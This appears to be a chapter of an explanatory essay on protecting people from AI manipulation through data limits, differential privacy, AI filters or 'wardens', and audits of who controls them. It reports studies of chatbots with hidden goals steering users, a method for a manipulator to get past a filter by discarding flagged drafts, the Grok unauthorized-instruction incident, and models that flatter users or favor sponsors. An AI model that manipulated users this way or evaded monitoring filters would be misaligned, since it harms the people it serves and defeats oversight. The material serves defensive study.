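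Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in 2025, is a model of people in general. They trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialized psychological models did. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later reported that Centaur still predicted choices well in some tasks without the instructions, so it may have learned habits in how people choose more than how they understand a task. That difference might not matter to an attacker. The adversary that steered people toward one of two squares had also learned entirely from other people's choices.

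Centaur predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices in the same session. Those choices are data about the individual, but they cover a few minutes of play, and no privacy setting would keep them from the program running the game.

### Collecting less

Data minimization means collecting only the personal data that a task requires and deleting it afterward. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. In 2024 the EU's highest court applied this rule to Meta, holding that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without limiting how long it uses the data and which types it uses.

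The main advantage of data minimization is that it works against attackers nobody has thought of yet. Thieves can't steal a record that doesn't exist, and nobody can use a better model in ten years to learn something new from it. Other defenses have to keep working for as long as the data exists.

The weakness of data minimization is that it still lets a service collect any personal information necessary for its purpose. An app that gives relationship advice, for example, needs to know about a user's marriage, though a navigation app doesn't. Minimization also does nothing about information that other people disclose, such as a friend's uploaded address book, or about what an attacker can infer from what is typical of people of the same age in the same town.

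### Differential privacy

Sometimes an organization has a good reason to collect data and wants to publish what it learned without exposing anyone. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. The method adds carefully measured randomness, so that for every possible result

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

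and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε, set by the organization, is the strength of the promise, and smaller is stronger. A result is at most e^ε times likelier because someone's record was included.

Suppose a company publishes such a result, and a swindler uses it to decide whom to call. If a woman's record were left out, she would have a 10 percent chance of a call. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including her record can raise that chance to at most 11.1 percent. With ε = 3, e^ε is about 20, which puts the limit at 200 percent, so this bound is useless. The guarantee also limits how far her chance of not being called can fall, which helps slightly. That chance was 90 percent and can fall to no less than about a twentieth of that, or 4.5 percent. Her chance of a call can therefore rise from 10 percent to as much as 95.5 percent.

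These are worst cases, and the real risk is usually lower. But the guarantee weakens with each result published from the same data, because the values of ε add up. Thirty results at ε = 0.1 have a combined guarantee of only ε = 3. The US Census Bureau used a total of about 19.6 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census, which in theory lets one person's record make a result 300 million times more likely.

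Even a strong differential privacy guarantee doesn't hide facts about people in general, and Dwork and her colleagues never meant it to. Say a company shows a new screen to 500,000 users and counts how many click. Each user changes the count by at most one, so adding noise of about ten clicks is enough for ε = 0.1. If the screen raises the click rate by 1.4 percentage points, the average effect of a government nudge, it will produce about 7,000 extra clicks, which the company will easily see through the noise. The company learns how to influence its users while protecting each user's privacy, and it can then use the same screen on people who refused to take part.

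### An attacker in the conversation

Differential privacy can't protect people from someone who is talking to them. It limits what a third party can learn about any one person from a collection of records, but the other party to a conversation reads that person's messages directly. A chatbot could apply it to its own replies, but with the privacy parameter ε at 0.1, it would have to answer nearly the same way whatever the user typed, which would make it useless.

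The Behavioural Insights Team (2025) points to evidence that models already adjust their behavior to attributes they perceive in a user, sometimes in worrying ways, such as refusing a dangerous request from some kinds of people but not others.

A chatbot without a memory would at least have to learn about the person again each day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of giving a model information about the person. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third received neither. Personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information. But changes in how close people felt to the model, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mostly from talking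 to it repeatedly, so deleting its memory would not have prevented them.

A device can also reveal things a person never says. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had a chatbot argue against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them, about 3.2 times the odds. Some American states now have laws protecting brain data, but these don't obviously cover pupil measurements.

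The study is tiny, and its result may have a simpler explanation than the chatbot's access to the signals. When the chatbot had the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more statements, which alone might have made it more persuasive. A control condition with the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data would have shown whether the signals themselves mattered.

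### What limits on data can buy

At present, withholding data from a persuader probably makes its arguments only slightly less effective, but it should do more to stop attackers from finding victims. The experiments on personalization can't measure this second effect, because they assign people to messages at random, while a real swindler chooses whom to call. If one person in a hundred would fall for a scheme, but one in five people on a stolen list of recent gamblers would, the list cuts the average number of calls per victim from 100 to five. A political campaign gains less from such a list, since it needs to persuade many people, most of whom aren't unusually susceptible.

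Limits on data would in most respects give less protection against an attacker with an excellent general model of humans, because such an attacker could infer more from each piece of information. If people fall into a hundred or so types that call for different approaches, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to tell the types apart. Most people reveal that much in the first minute of a conversation, so they could keep it from an attacker only by not having the conversation.

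An attacker can't deduce some facts about a person from a general model, however good, because nothing else about the person predicts them. These include passwords, secret debts, the sound of a daughter's voice and what a man's late wife used to call him. Impersonation and blackmail depend on facts like these. The attacker has to get them from a record or from someone who knows, so keeping them out of databases would still be worthwhile.

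## AI filters that screen what reaches a person

People who can't stop an attacker from understanding them can still have an AI screen what the attacker sends. Spam filters already do something similar, but manipulation is harder to detect than spam because a manipulative message can be true, polite and relevant. In one recent experiment, an AI that only watched the conversation and gave advice cut a manipulator's success rate by more than half. It is much less clear whether such a filter would work against a manipulator that had practiced against it, or one whose messages looked like honest conversation.

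### What a filter can do to a message

The simplest cognitive firewall blocks messages, which protects even people who would ignore a warning. Blocking suits scams, since the recipient loses almost nothing by missing one, but it is a poor way to handle arguments because she also misses any good reasons they contain. She usually can't tell that anything is missing, so she can't correct the filter's mistakes, and whoever runs the filter could exploit this.

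Delaying a message gives the recipient time to cool off or ask a friend. It also reduces AI's speed advantage. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers slowed and shortened its replies. But delays would also slow honest conversations, and some bad arguments would still seem convincing the next day.

Any filter causes some delay because reading takes time. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a way to limit that delay in a system that protects web-browsing AI agents rather than people. Quick checks run on the user's own device, and only ambiguous cases go to a large model elsewhere. The quick checks would catch a scam with a suspicious link, but a manipulator's ordinary-looking messages might well pass them.

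A filter could also rephrase a message to remove flattery and false urgency. The recipient would no longer be reading what the other person wrote, which would be a real loss in a letter from a friend. Rephrasing also may not protect people much, because they are persuaded mostly by facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without clearly weakening their effect. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and a filter that removed those from messages would leave people with little worth reading.

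Annotation leaves the message intact and adds a warning, but a vague warning may do little. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. The researchers labeled these products "Sponsored" and told everyone about the promotion beforehand, yet 55.5 percent of shoppers chose a promoted product, compared with about 20 percent expected from random choice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results for short warnings, based on two studies with 3,208 people. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. That may be a good sign, since the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, and a defense shouldn't stop people from listening to good arguments.

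More detailed annotations can work very well. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 Americans ask for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half saw a notice after the third reply, along with tags under the manipulative replies that named the kind of pressure. Clicking a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden motive. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief without the annotations and 3.3 points with them.

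The annotations came from the manipulator, which had to choose its tactic before writing each reply. A real filter would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues had a language model label replies from the text alone, its labels agreed with the researchers' labels barely more than chance would produce (a kappa of at most 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two researchers who labeled the replies agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49).

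Annotation takes up the user's attention, and people tend to stop noticing warnings they see often. Too many warnings could also make people distrust honest advice. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "protective honeypot", in which warnings reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator when they should leave. Even with the annotations, people did not resist in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged the model's motives in fewer than one in twenty.

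The last option is for the filter to add counterarguments and evidence that a message leaves out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AIs may often be able to persuade without lying, by highlighting some of the evidence and ignoring the rest. Adding the missing evidence addresses this directly, while blocking and rephrasing do little because every sentence in the message may be true and reasonable.

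This approach gives the user more to read and may make them dependent on the filter. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI made people believe fewer falsehoods but did not make them better at spotting falsehoods on their own. The filter also becomes a second persuader, and the user may agree with it only because it argues better than the first.

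### The warden experiment

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that combines annotation with advice. Their "warden" is an ordinary language model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences, with a risk level and one concrete suggestion. It cannot block or change anything, or see the adviser's private reasoning.

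In the preregistered experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after chatting with an AI adviser. Two of each person's four advisers, picked at random, were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal. Some people had a warden for all four decisions, and the rest had none. The advisers were Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model.

People made the dishonest adviser's preferred decision 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one.

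| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Drop in its success with a warden (points) | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (could be chance) | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| File access | Access to the person's whole home folder | 39 | People granted less access but usually offered a narrower alternative |
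| Board pitch | The bolder plan, which might pay less | 38 | More people made the better choice |
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 | Some people became too cautious |

When the adviser was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden than without one. In the investment task, one warden cautioned that the honest broker was "consistently emphasizing" a particular fund, but the broker emphasized it because it had the best expected return.

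Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common manipulators are. If falling for a manipulator and ignoring an honest adviser are equally bad, the warden helps on balance only when more than about 20 percent of advisers are manipulators, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 35) ≈ 0.2. If falling for a manipulator is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2.4 percent. A warden therefore makes sense for a large transfer of money to a stranger, but probably not for every question someone asks a chatbot.

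The dishonest advisers sometimes received the person's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This information had no reliable effect on their success rate. The change ranged from a 19-point drop to a 20-point rise, depending on the decision, and none of the differences was significant.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models played every part, including the person. These covered 14 situations, such as a sandboxed AI asking its safety operator for internet access. Wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. They also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than in the experiment with people.

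The simulations also tested how capable a warden has to be. The manipulators succeeded in 13.5 percent of conversations when the warden was no more capable than the model it was protecting, 12.8 percent with a mid-level warden, and 10.8 percent with a warden as capable as the manipulator. A weak warden therefore provided most of the benefit. The warden's ability to explain its concerns mattered more than its capability, and manipulators did 23 points worse against wardens that could explain than against those that could only signal a risk. The simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect real people.

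### Attackers who adapt

The experiment with people included 240 conversations with dishonest advisers, about 30 with a warden and 30 without for each decision. That is enough to show that the warden helped overall, but not which decisions it helps with most. Nobody made the decisions without an adviser, so some of the 30.4 percent may simply have preferred the option the adviser was pushing. Each chat lasted only 9 to 11 turns, and people might stop reading a warden's notes after a month. The decisions also had answers the researchers considered right, unlike most moral and political questions.

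The most serious limitation is that nobody trained the manipulators to get past the warden. A manipulator with a copy of the warden could draft many replies at each turn, as models in an earlier persuasion project did, and discard any that the copy flagged. Even if the warden caught nine out of ten manipulative drafts, the manipulator would need only ten drafts, on average, to get one through.

An attacker can sometimes cancel out a filter completely. Suppose the judge from *Bayesian Persuasion* gets a filter that finds proof of innocence for a random third of innocent defendants. The prosecutor's original investigation incriminated 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants, and the filter would clear 10 of them. But a prosecutor who knows about the filter can run a sloppier investigation that incriminates 45 innocent people. The filter then clears 15, leaving 30 innocent and 30 guilty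 defendants whom the judge can't tell apart. Because guilt is still as likely as innocence, she convicts all 60, as she did without the filter. The filter reduces convictions only if it clears more than four sevenths (about 57 percent) of innocent defendants.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to wardens, since few manipulators control the evidence as completely as this prosecutor does. But it shows why a filter's record against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence of how well it will do against those who take it into account.

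### The parity argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a person's AI can defend her against an attacker's AI if the two are evenly matched. He thinks recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing it. Suppose an attacker's AI drafts a thousand messages, predicts how each one would affect her, and sends the most effective one. Her AI, if equally capable, can make the same prediction when the message arrives, so it will detect that the message is likely to mislead her. It can then block the message, add a caveat, or report the sender.

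The evidence on this premise is mixed. The simulated wardens did well against more capable manipulators, but the classifier that Smith and colleagues tried could hardly identify tactics that another language model had used easily. However, a filter may only need to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than naming the exact tactic.

The next premise concerns information. Let *X* be the judgment that a person would reach by an ideal process of reflection. Her AI can't observe *X*. It observes *X*′, the judgment that she actually reaches after talking with other people, and uses it to make a best guess, *X*″, on which it then acts. If the AI has all the information that the attacker has, which we can call *I*, then

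E[*X*″ after the message | *I*] = *X*″ before the message.

The attacker can't predict which way a message will move the AI's guess. If the attacker could, the AI could too, and it would already have corrected for the change. The prosecutor faced the same constraint under Bayes's rule.

For example, a woman asks her AI to give some of her savings to charity, and its best guess is that she would choose 10 percent on reflection. An attacker sends her a heartbreaking story that raises the figure people name by about 5 percentage points, whether or not the charity does any good. She reads it and says 15 percent. Her AI corrects for the story's effect by subtracting 5 points, so it still gives 10 percent. If the story affects some people much more than others, this correction will be rough, and her answer will be less informative than if she hadn't read the story. That gives the AI a reason to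 warn her about the story or keep it from her.

This protects her savings but not her mind, because she still believes in giving 15 percent. An AI that gives 10 is overruling her. Christiano acknowledged that an AI that really deferred to her would not treat her words merely as evidence of what she would think under better conditions.

The result also protects beliefs only on average. An attacker who can choose what evidence a well-informed AI sees could still change its yes-or-no decisions, as the prosecutor changed the judge's.

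Christiano did not expect filtering to be most of the solution. He also counted on reputations, which help people decide whom to talk to, and on legal liability for manipulators. He compared the whole problem to computer security, saying it didn't seem especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilization to cope with.

### Attacks that look like honest conversation

Wei Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attack in which Dai tells an AI to talk with Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some moral theory and starts spreading it. Each message would look like a normal part of a conversation about ethics, so it is unclear what a filter could flag.

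Christiano had good answers for simpler attacks. If a message contains a false claim, the filter can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the filter can help the person follow whatever policy she has on threats. But the person and her AI may both be unable to detect a subtle error in moral philosophy. Dai thought they couldn't expect to detect one unless someone first worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

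Dai also thought filters would be harder to train than manipulators, because a filter needs some way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. The two researchers who labeled manipulative replies agreed moderately with each other, which suggests Dai was right, since a filter trained on such labels would inherit the disagreement.

Dai suggested one way a filter might work, mainly to show what was wrong with it. The filter could model what each of a person's friends would normally say and flag anything surprising as a sign that an attacker had manipulated them. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Someone's own AI might warn them that sharing an unexpected new idea would make their friends' filters more likely to block them. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted. People might not even be able to work together to fix the filters, because a proposal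 to change them could be an attack.

Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects instead of guessing whether the speaker could be trusted. His reply to Dai rests on the idea that small pushes in one direction eventually become visible.

Suppose honest messages about a moral theory shift a listener's belief by amounts that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. An attacker's AI drafts ten such messages and sends the one that shifts belief most toward the theory. On average, that message produces a shift of 1.54 units. About one honest message in sixteen shifts belief at least that far toward the theory, so one such message would not stand out.

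After twenty messages, the listener has moved about 20 × 1.54 = 30.8 units. The total effect of twenty honest messages would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 units, so the listener has drifted

30.8 / 4.5 ≈ 7 standard deviations.

The chance that honest messages would cause that much drift is about one in 300 billion. A filter that adds up the effects would catch the attacker long before then. If it raised the alarm when the chance fell to one in a thousand, it would typically do so after about four messages, when the listener had moved about 6 units.

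A subtler attacker would move the listener further before setting off the same alarm. Choosing the better of two drafts gains only 0.56 units per message, but the alarm would typically take about 30 messages to go off, and by then the listener would have moved about 17 units. However, the slower attack would also give the listener more time to hear from other people.

A more basic difficulty is that the assumption of honest messages pushing equally in both directions is often wrong. Someone who believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old and starts reading about geology will find nearly all the evidence pushing the same way, because the Earth is much older. If the moral theory is right, honest messages about it might also average 1.54 units, and twenty of them would produce the same drift as the attack.

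A listener with well-calibrated beliefs wouldn't expect to drift in any particular direction, so a long drift means that something was wrong, but it may have been the listener's starting belief. The filter could tell the difference if it had access to the nine drafts that the attacker threw away. Without them, it needs to estimate how far honest messages would have moved the listener. That requires knowing roughly what honest inquiry would conclude, which is what the listener was trying to find out. In a simple case of this problem, the warden warned people about the honest broker because it detected a steady push toward one fund and didn't recognize that the push was justified.

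Christiano accepted that a filter could fail in this way, but only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but the person and her AI don't. Otherwise the AI could assess the arguments itself. This narrows the problem a great deal for factual questions, but much less for moral questions, where people learn from each other's experiences and intuitions and nobody can check the answer.

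### What the argument requires

Parity requires a defender as capable as the attacker, though the results with simulated wardens suggest that a somewhat weaker one may be enough for now. Even an equally capable filter can be expensive, because it has to read everything while an attacker can concentrate on a few important messages. If one message in a hundred is an attack, putting as much effort into checking every message as the attacker put into that one costs the defender a hundred times as much. Checking only suspicious messages saves money, but Dai's attacker specializes in messages that don't look suspicious.

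Equal information is harder to achieve. The annotations that reduced belief change by 78 percent came from a filter that had access to the manipulator's plan, so they show roughly what a filter could do if it knew as much as the attacker. Ordinary filters don't see the attacker's plan or discarded drafts. But an AI that has worked for someone for years may know her far better than a stranger does, and it can compare what many people are telling her, so it could notice if twenty accounts each sent her a message pushing toward the same conclusion.

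The argument also needs an account of good deliberation, so that the filter has a standard to compare a drift with. Discussions that people already trust might serve as a substitute, as deliberative polls did when Hewitt and colleagues measured the influence of chatbots. This could work for tax policy but offers little help with a new moral idea that no trusted group has discussed.

Christiano suggested postponing the hardest moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development is over. In the meantime, people could tell their AIs not to treat messages from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He worried that people might not do this, and might instead keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them. This worried him more than whether they could learn to trust each other again afterward.

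## Who controls the filter

A good filter is dangerous if the wrong person controls it, because someone who trusts her filter stops checking messages herself and never sees what it blocks. An unexpected witness could have upset the prosecutor's plan in *Bayesian Persuasion*, but anyone who controlled the judge's filter could have kept that witness away from her.

A biased personal filter is harder to detect than a biased newspaper, which readers can compare with other papers. The filter shows each person a different selection, and it may also screen messages from friends who would have pointed out the bias.

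Suppose manipulators would cause a woman to make ten bad decisions a year if she had no filter, and five if she had an honest one. A captured filter influences everything she reads, so suppose it would cause 200. If *c* is the chance of capture, she should expect

5(1 − *c*) + 200*c*

bad decisions a year. That is fewer than ten only if *c* is below about 2.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but the threshold will be low whenever a captured filter can do much more harm than an honest one prevents.

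### Owners, insiders and intruders

A filter can end up working against its user in several ways. In the last row of the table, this happens even though nobody has captured the filter.

| Who is responsible | What happens | Why the user may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company trains or instructs the filter to serve its own interests | The change arrives in a routine update |
| Government | Officials make the company hide certain views | The company may not be free to say so |
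| Advertiser | A business pays for favorable treatment | A paid recommendation reads like ordinary advice |
| Intruder | Someone changes the filter's instructions without permission | The company may not know either |
| Nobody | Training leaves the filter with leanings that no one chose | The user may share them |

Some governments do this openly. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values".

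The best-known case of tampering with an assistant's instructions involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

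xAI already had a review process for such changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had circumvented it. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. The company has since published Grok's instructions online.

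This account comes from xAI, so outsiders can't tell whether someone defied the company's owner or did what the owner wanted. The change was unusually easy to notice because Grok's replies were public and plainly off topic. If someone had told a private filter to leave out certain sources, users would have seen nothing strange.

### Steering that nobody ordered

Assistants use persuasive techniques even when nobody tells them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations that opened with questions based on 40 popular Reddit posts, on subjects such as politics and mental health. Language models played both the user and the assistant, and another model checked the assistants' replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It detected at least one technique in all but three of the assistants' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4 percent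 of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

The near-perfect score is less alarming than it sounds. The list of techniques includes logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' replies, and anyone who gives a reason for their advice is making a logical appeal. A long reply also has more room for techniques than a Reddit comment. As Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge, using a persuasive technique doesn't necessarily persuade anyone.

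The result for framing, or presenting facts in a way that favors one reading, is more worrying. Framing appeared in about 34 percent of the models' replies and 5 percent of the human ones. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became more common, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21 percent to 4 percent. An auditor could treat a similar drop as a warning sign, though a careful manipulator could hide it by adding a thoughtful question to each message.

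The comparison with deliberative polls is better evidence that unprompted conversations change minds, because opinions moved even though nobody told the models to persuade. Models would need leanings to steer people in a consistent direction, and they do seem to have some. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that on some topics OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini leaned the same way whatever the user's stance. For example, it consistently opposed whichever side had started a military operation. A filter built on such a model might be quicker to call an argument for war manipulative than an equally good argument against it.

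On other topics, models tend to favor the user's views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that people who state their ideology, or just phrase a question in one side's terms, get answers closer to their own position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes this to training, in which human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A filter with the same bias would let through weak arguments for what its user already believes, and the user would be unlikely to complain.

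### Advertising in chatbots

Companies sell advertisers access, so advertisers don't need to break in. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

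According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, are always labeled, and appear separately from the answers. Advertisers cannot read conversations, but OpenAI uses the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads to choose which ads to show. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let users chat with a business-sponsored agent after clicking an ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*).

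Separating advertisements from answers matters a great deal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports bookshop experiments in which researchers promoted a random fifth of the books in different ways.

| How the shop promoted its sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Average accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
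| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, but letting the chatbot argue for them more than doubled the share of shoppers who chose them. When the chatbot hid the promotion, it lost about half its advantage over search, but the promotion became much harder to detect. After learning which books had been promoted, only about 5 percent of shoppers in the persuasion groups switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar. The stakes were low, but the experiment suggests that a company that broke its promise could gain a lot before many customers noticed.

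Models differ in how readily they side with a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that were mildly instructed to favor a sponsor and then helped someone choose between two flights. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

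Anthropic has promised to keep its AI model, Claude, free of advertisements. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from Claude's responses would reward the company for prolonging conversations, and that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so this argument also suits its business. The company reserves the right to change this policy and promises only to explain why if it does.

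### Filters and moral progress

A filter could also do harm while working as its makers intended. Wei Dai worried that moral progress would come to depend on what filters predict, and a historical example shows why.

Dai's hypothetical filter flags anything a friend would not normally say. If someone had trained it on British letters from 1750, when few people publicly opposed slavery, a friend who suddenly became an abolitionist would have looked like the victim of an attack. His own AI might have advised him to keep quiet to avoid being blocked. If he had, the next filter would have been trained on letters that made abolitionists seem even rarer than they were.

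Dai thought a bad early model could make the failure permanent if people couldn't trust each other's proposals for fixing it. Whoever trained the first widely used filters would then have lasting influence over other people's morals, perhaps without wanting it.

This worry applies most to filters that block messages and that nearly everyone uses. If the filter only labeled the message as out of character, the abolitionist's friend could still read it and ask him about it. Paul Christiano's alternative, judging a message by its effects, would not penalize ideas just for being surprising. But the filter would still need a standard for which effects are bad, and its developer would probably choose it.

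### Owning a filter, or using several

Someone who runs a filter on her own computer doesn't have to worry that a company will suddenly change the filter's instructions. Her filter would usually be weaker than the best commercial models, but in the simulated warden experiments, weak wardens provided most of the benefit. She would still depend on whoever trained the model, who could have hidden changes in it, and she would have to keep intruders off her computer, which most people do less well than a large company.

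Using several filters protects her even if one of them goes bad. Suppose she uses five and follows the majority, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of capture. The chance that at least three are captured is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. This is well below the 2.6 percent threshold in the earlier example, whereas a single filter with a 10 percent risk would be worse than none.

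But if all five companies build on the same base model, and the flaw is in that model, one attack captures every filter and the risk stays near 10 percent. Suppose instead that each filter's 10 percent includes a 2 percent chance of a flaw common to all five. The chance of losing the majority is then about 2.5 percent, nearly three times what it would be if the filters failed independently.

Real models probably share some of their flaws. Companies train on much of the same text, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found models leaning toward liberal or progressive positions. Many of those studies used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) considers a less than ideal measure. But Poungpeth and colleagues found clear differences in style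 between models, with Qwen3 offering more affirmation and Claude Sonnet 4 more evidence.

With five filters, five companies also read her messages. If each filter independently has a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A majority vote among the filters would limit a single captured filter's influence on what she reads, but would not stop it from passing on her secrets.

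An easier independent check is to look at a random sample of the messages the filter blocks. If she would have wanted 5 percent of them, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of those about 95 percent of the time. Her email provider, or someone else outside the filter company, would have to keep the blocked messages and draw the sample, because a captured filter could pick 60 obvious scams. This check would be more likely to catch a filter that hides ordinary letters than one that hides a few subtle arguments.

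### Audits, rules and loyalty

Outside auditors can question a filter thousands of times, which no user would do. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* points out that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. A filter's answers also vary with who seems to be asking, so it could look balanced on average while steering each group of users differently. *Templated or fully synthetic?* found that the wording of test questions affects the result too, with GPT 5.4 mini giving more hedged answers to questions written by a language model than to ones made from a template. Auditors would do best to compare the answers to matched requests from many kinds of users and to inspect the instructions the company actually runs. Published instructions may differ from those, and they don't show changes made in training.

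Developers have also published rules against manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity". This commitment doesn't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which describes the 2025 version of the spec, reports that those companies could not have a model pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and could lose access if they did. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

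Employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to such rules, but the rules don't stop someone who is willing to break them. xAI, for example, said the change to Grok had violated the company's own policies.

A legal duty of loyalty would go further by requiring a filter's provider to put the user's interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must with a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed related duties for online companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, which conflict with users' interests when profits come from advertising. The objection is weaker for a filter that users pay for. A lawsuit could also force a company to hand over the instructions and logs that auditors lack, though a user would first have to suspect a problem.

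### Protecting people who choose badly

All these remedies suit people who have the time and knowledge to compare filters. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher of the same surname) points out that most citizens have little time, money or energy to spend on politics. Manipulators can exploit this, while better-informed people remain nearly immune. He considers this inequality unjust because people have a deep interest in understanding politics and often can't be held fully responsible for knowing little about it.

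This supports some form of central protection, especially for children and for people whom swindlers have already targeted. Governments could require a basic filter on every phone, for instance. Christiano would rather change people's working lives so that more of them could become politically sophisticated. The US Senate is considering a narrower measure, a bill from Senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot advertising to minors without appointing anyone to judge which messages manipulate them.

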